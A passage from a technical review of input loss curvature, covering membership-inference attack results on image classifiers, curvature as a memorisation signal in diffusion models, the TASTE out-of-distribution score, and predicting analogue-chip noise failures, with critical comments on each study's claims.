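| Curvature, negative log-likelihood | 77.5% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Curvature, likelihood ratio | 72.3% | 90.2% | 58.9% |
| Confidence, likelihood ratio | 73.5% | 88.9% | 61.7% |
| Loss alone | 63.2% | 82.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss, adjusted for the example's difficulty | 76.5% | 81.1% | 61.5% |
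| Loss, compared with its whole distribution | 75.8% | 90.9% | 67.3% |

The better curvature attack came first on all three datasets, but it beat the best loss-based attack by only 1.0 to 2.6 points. The two likelihood-ratio attacks are more directly comparable, because both fit bell curves to the scores of networks trained with and without the image. Of these two, the curvature version did better on CIFAR-100 and the confidence version did better on the other two datasets. The curvature attacks also query the network at extra points around each image, which could account for part of their advantage.

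Ravikumar and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer curvature over output probabilities on large datasets. They derive an upper bound on how much an example's presence in the training set can shift the distribution of each score, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is ε for output probabilities but grows with the size of the dataset for curvature. They conclude that curvature is the better score once its bound exceeds ε, provided that both bounds are tight.

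This condition can't hold, because differential privacy restricts everything anyone can compute from the trained network, including curvature scores. The divergence for curvature therefore can't exceed ε either, so any curvature limit above ε is not tight. The case for curvature rests on the experiments, in which the better version outperformed earlier attacks once the training set contained about 10% of CIFAR-100, or 5,000 images.

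### Memorisation in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and sometimes reproduces its training images. It has no softmax over classes, so class confidence can't serve as a simpler signal of memorisation. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the denoising loss's input Hessian. They trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images and two on photographs of faces.

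In the face models, average curvature on validation images diverged from curvature on training images at about the point where copying began to accelerate. In the ImageNet models, validation loss fell throughout training and did not reveal memorisation, but validation curvature reached a minimum and then rose. But the signal can come late. On ImageNet, the relative gap between training and validation curvature peaked after about 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already memorising.

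Sule and colleagues found that curvature was much less useful for individual images. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others, but once a model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it.

### TASTE: inputs unlike the training data

To find unusual inputs that matter to the classifier, TASTE, the method of Kozyra and Reinert, combines the classifier's output f, usually the probability of the predicted class, with the density π of the training data:

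T(x) = Δf(x) + u(x)·∇f(x)

Δf is the Laplacian of f, the trace of its Hessian. The vector u is the gradient of log π and points towards inputs that are more common in the training data. A separate model, such as a diffusion model, estimates u.

For smooth functions, T averages to zero over the training distribution. For example, if x is a single number with a standard normal distribution and f = x², then u = −x and T = 2 − 2x². T averages to zero because the average of x² is 1, but at an unusual input such as x = 3, T is −16. Kozyra and Reinert subtract the average of T on training data to correct for errors in u, then flag an input if the size of the result exceeds a threshold set on held-out training data.

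For a ReLU network with a softmax output, the trace formula for a class probability removes all the second derivatives:

T = p_k[‖w_k − m‖² − Σ_j p_j ‖w_j − m‖² + u·(w_k − m)]

Here w_k is the gradient of logit k, and m is the probability-weighted average of these gradients. The formula leaves out the curvature at the borders between linear regions, so T no longer has to average to zero on training data. Subtracting the training average corrects this too, as long as the data haven't shifted.

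With two classes, the formula becomes

T = p(1 − p)[(1 − 2p)‖a‖² + u·a]

The Laplacian depends only on confidence and the steepness of the logits. The new information comes from u·a, which indicates whether the data become more or less common in the direction that changes the prediction.

The score can miss an unusual input when the network is confident about it. In the earlier example with a = (3, 4), an input with margin 2 and u·a = −5 gets a score of −2.5. An input with margin 10 gets only −0.02, even if the input is so far out in the tail of the data that u·a is −500. This is a concern for ReLU networks, which Hein and colleagues proved can become extremely confident far from the training data.

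In a two-feature experiment, Kozyra and Reinert shifted the data in different directions. The prediction error and the size of the TASTE score both peaked when the shift followed the direction to which the model was most sensitive, while a score based only on the data's density barely changed. They also tested the method on geometrically altered MNIST digits and on perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They describe it as competitive with established methods, with gains that depend on the kind of shift.

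### Failures on analogue chips

Analogue in-memory chips do a network's multiplications inside the memory that stores its weights. This saves energy but introduces noise. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, simulated such chips with software from IBM. They counted a failure when the ordinary digital network classified an image correctly but the simulated analogue version didn't. The table compares the tenth of the images with the lowest curvature and the tenth with the highest:

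| Dataset | ResNet-18, lowest | ResNet-18, highest | ResNet-50, lowest | ResNet-50, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% | 8.54% | 44.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 26.45% | 56.62% | 41.48% | 69.45% |
| ImageNet | 73.69% | 94.93% | 97.76% | 99.3% |

High-curvature images failed more often in every case. The difference was tiny for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the simulated noise ruined almost every prediction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chip could send high-curvature images to a more reliable digital circuit.

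The margin might predict these failures just as well. Suppose hardware noise changes the margin between two logits by a random amount with standard deviation 2. A prediction with margin 1 then flips 31% of the time, and one with margin 6 only 0.1% of the time. If the logits are equally steep around both images, the curvature is 80 times higher at the smaller margin. Curvature would then predict failures only because it reflects the margin, which the digital network provides without gradients. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare curvature with margin, confidence or loss, so their results don't show that a chip would benefit from calculating curvature.
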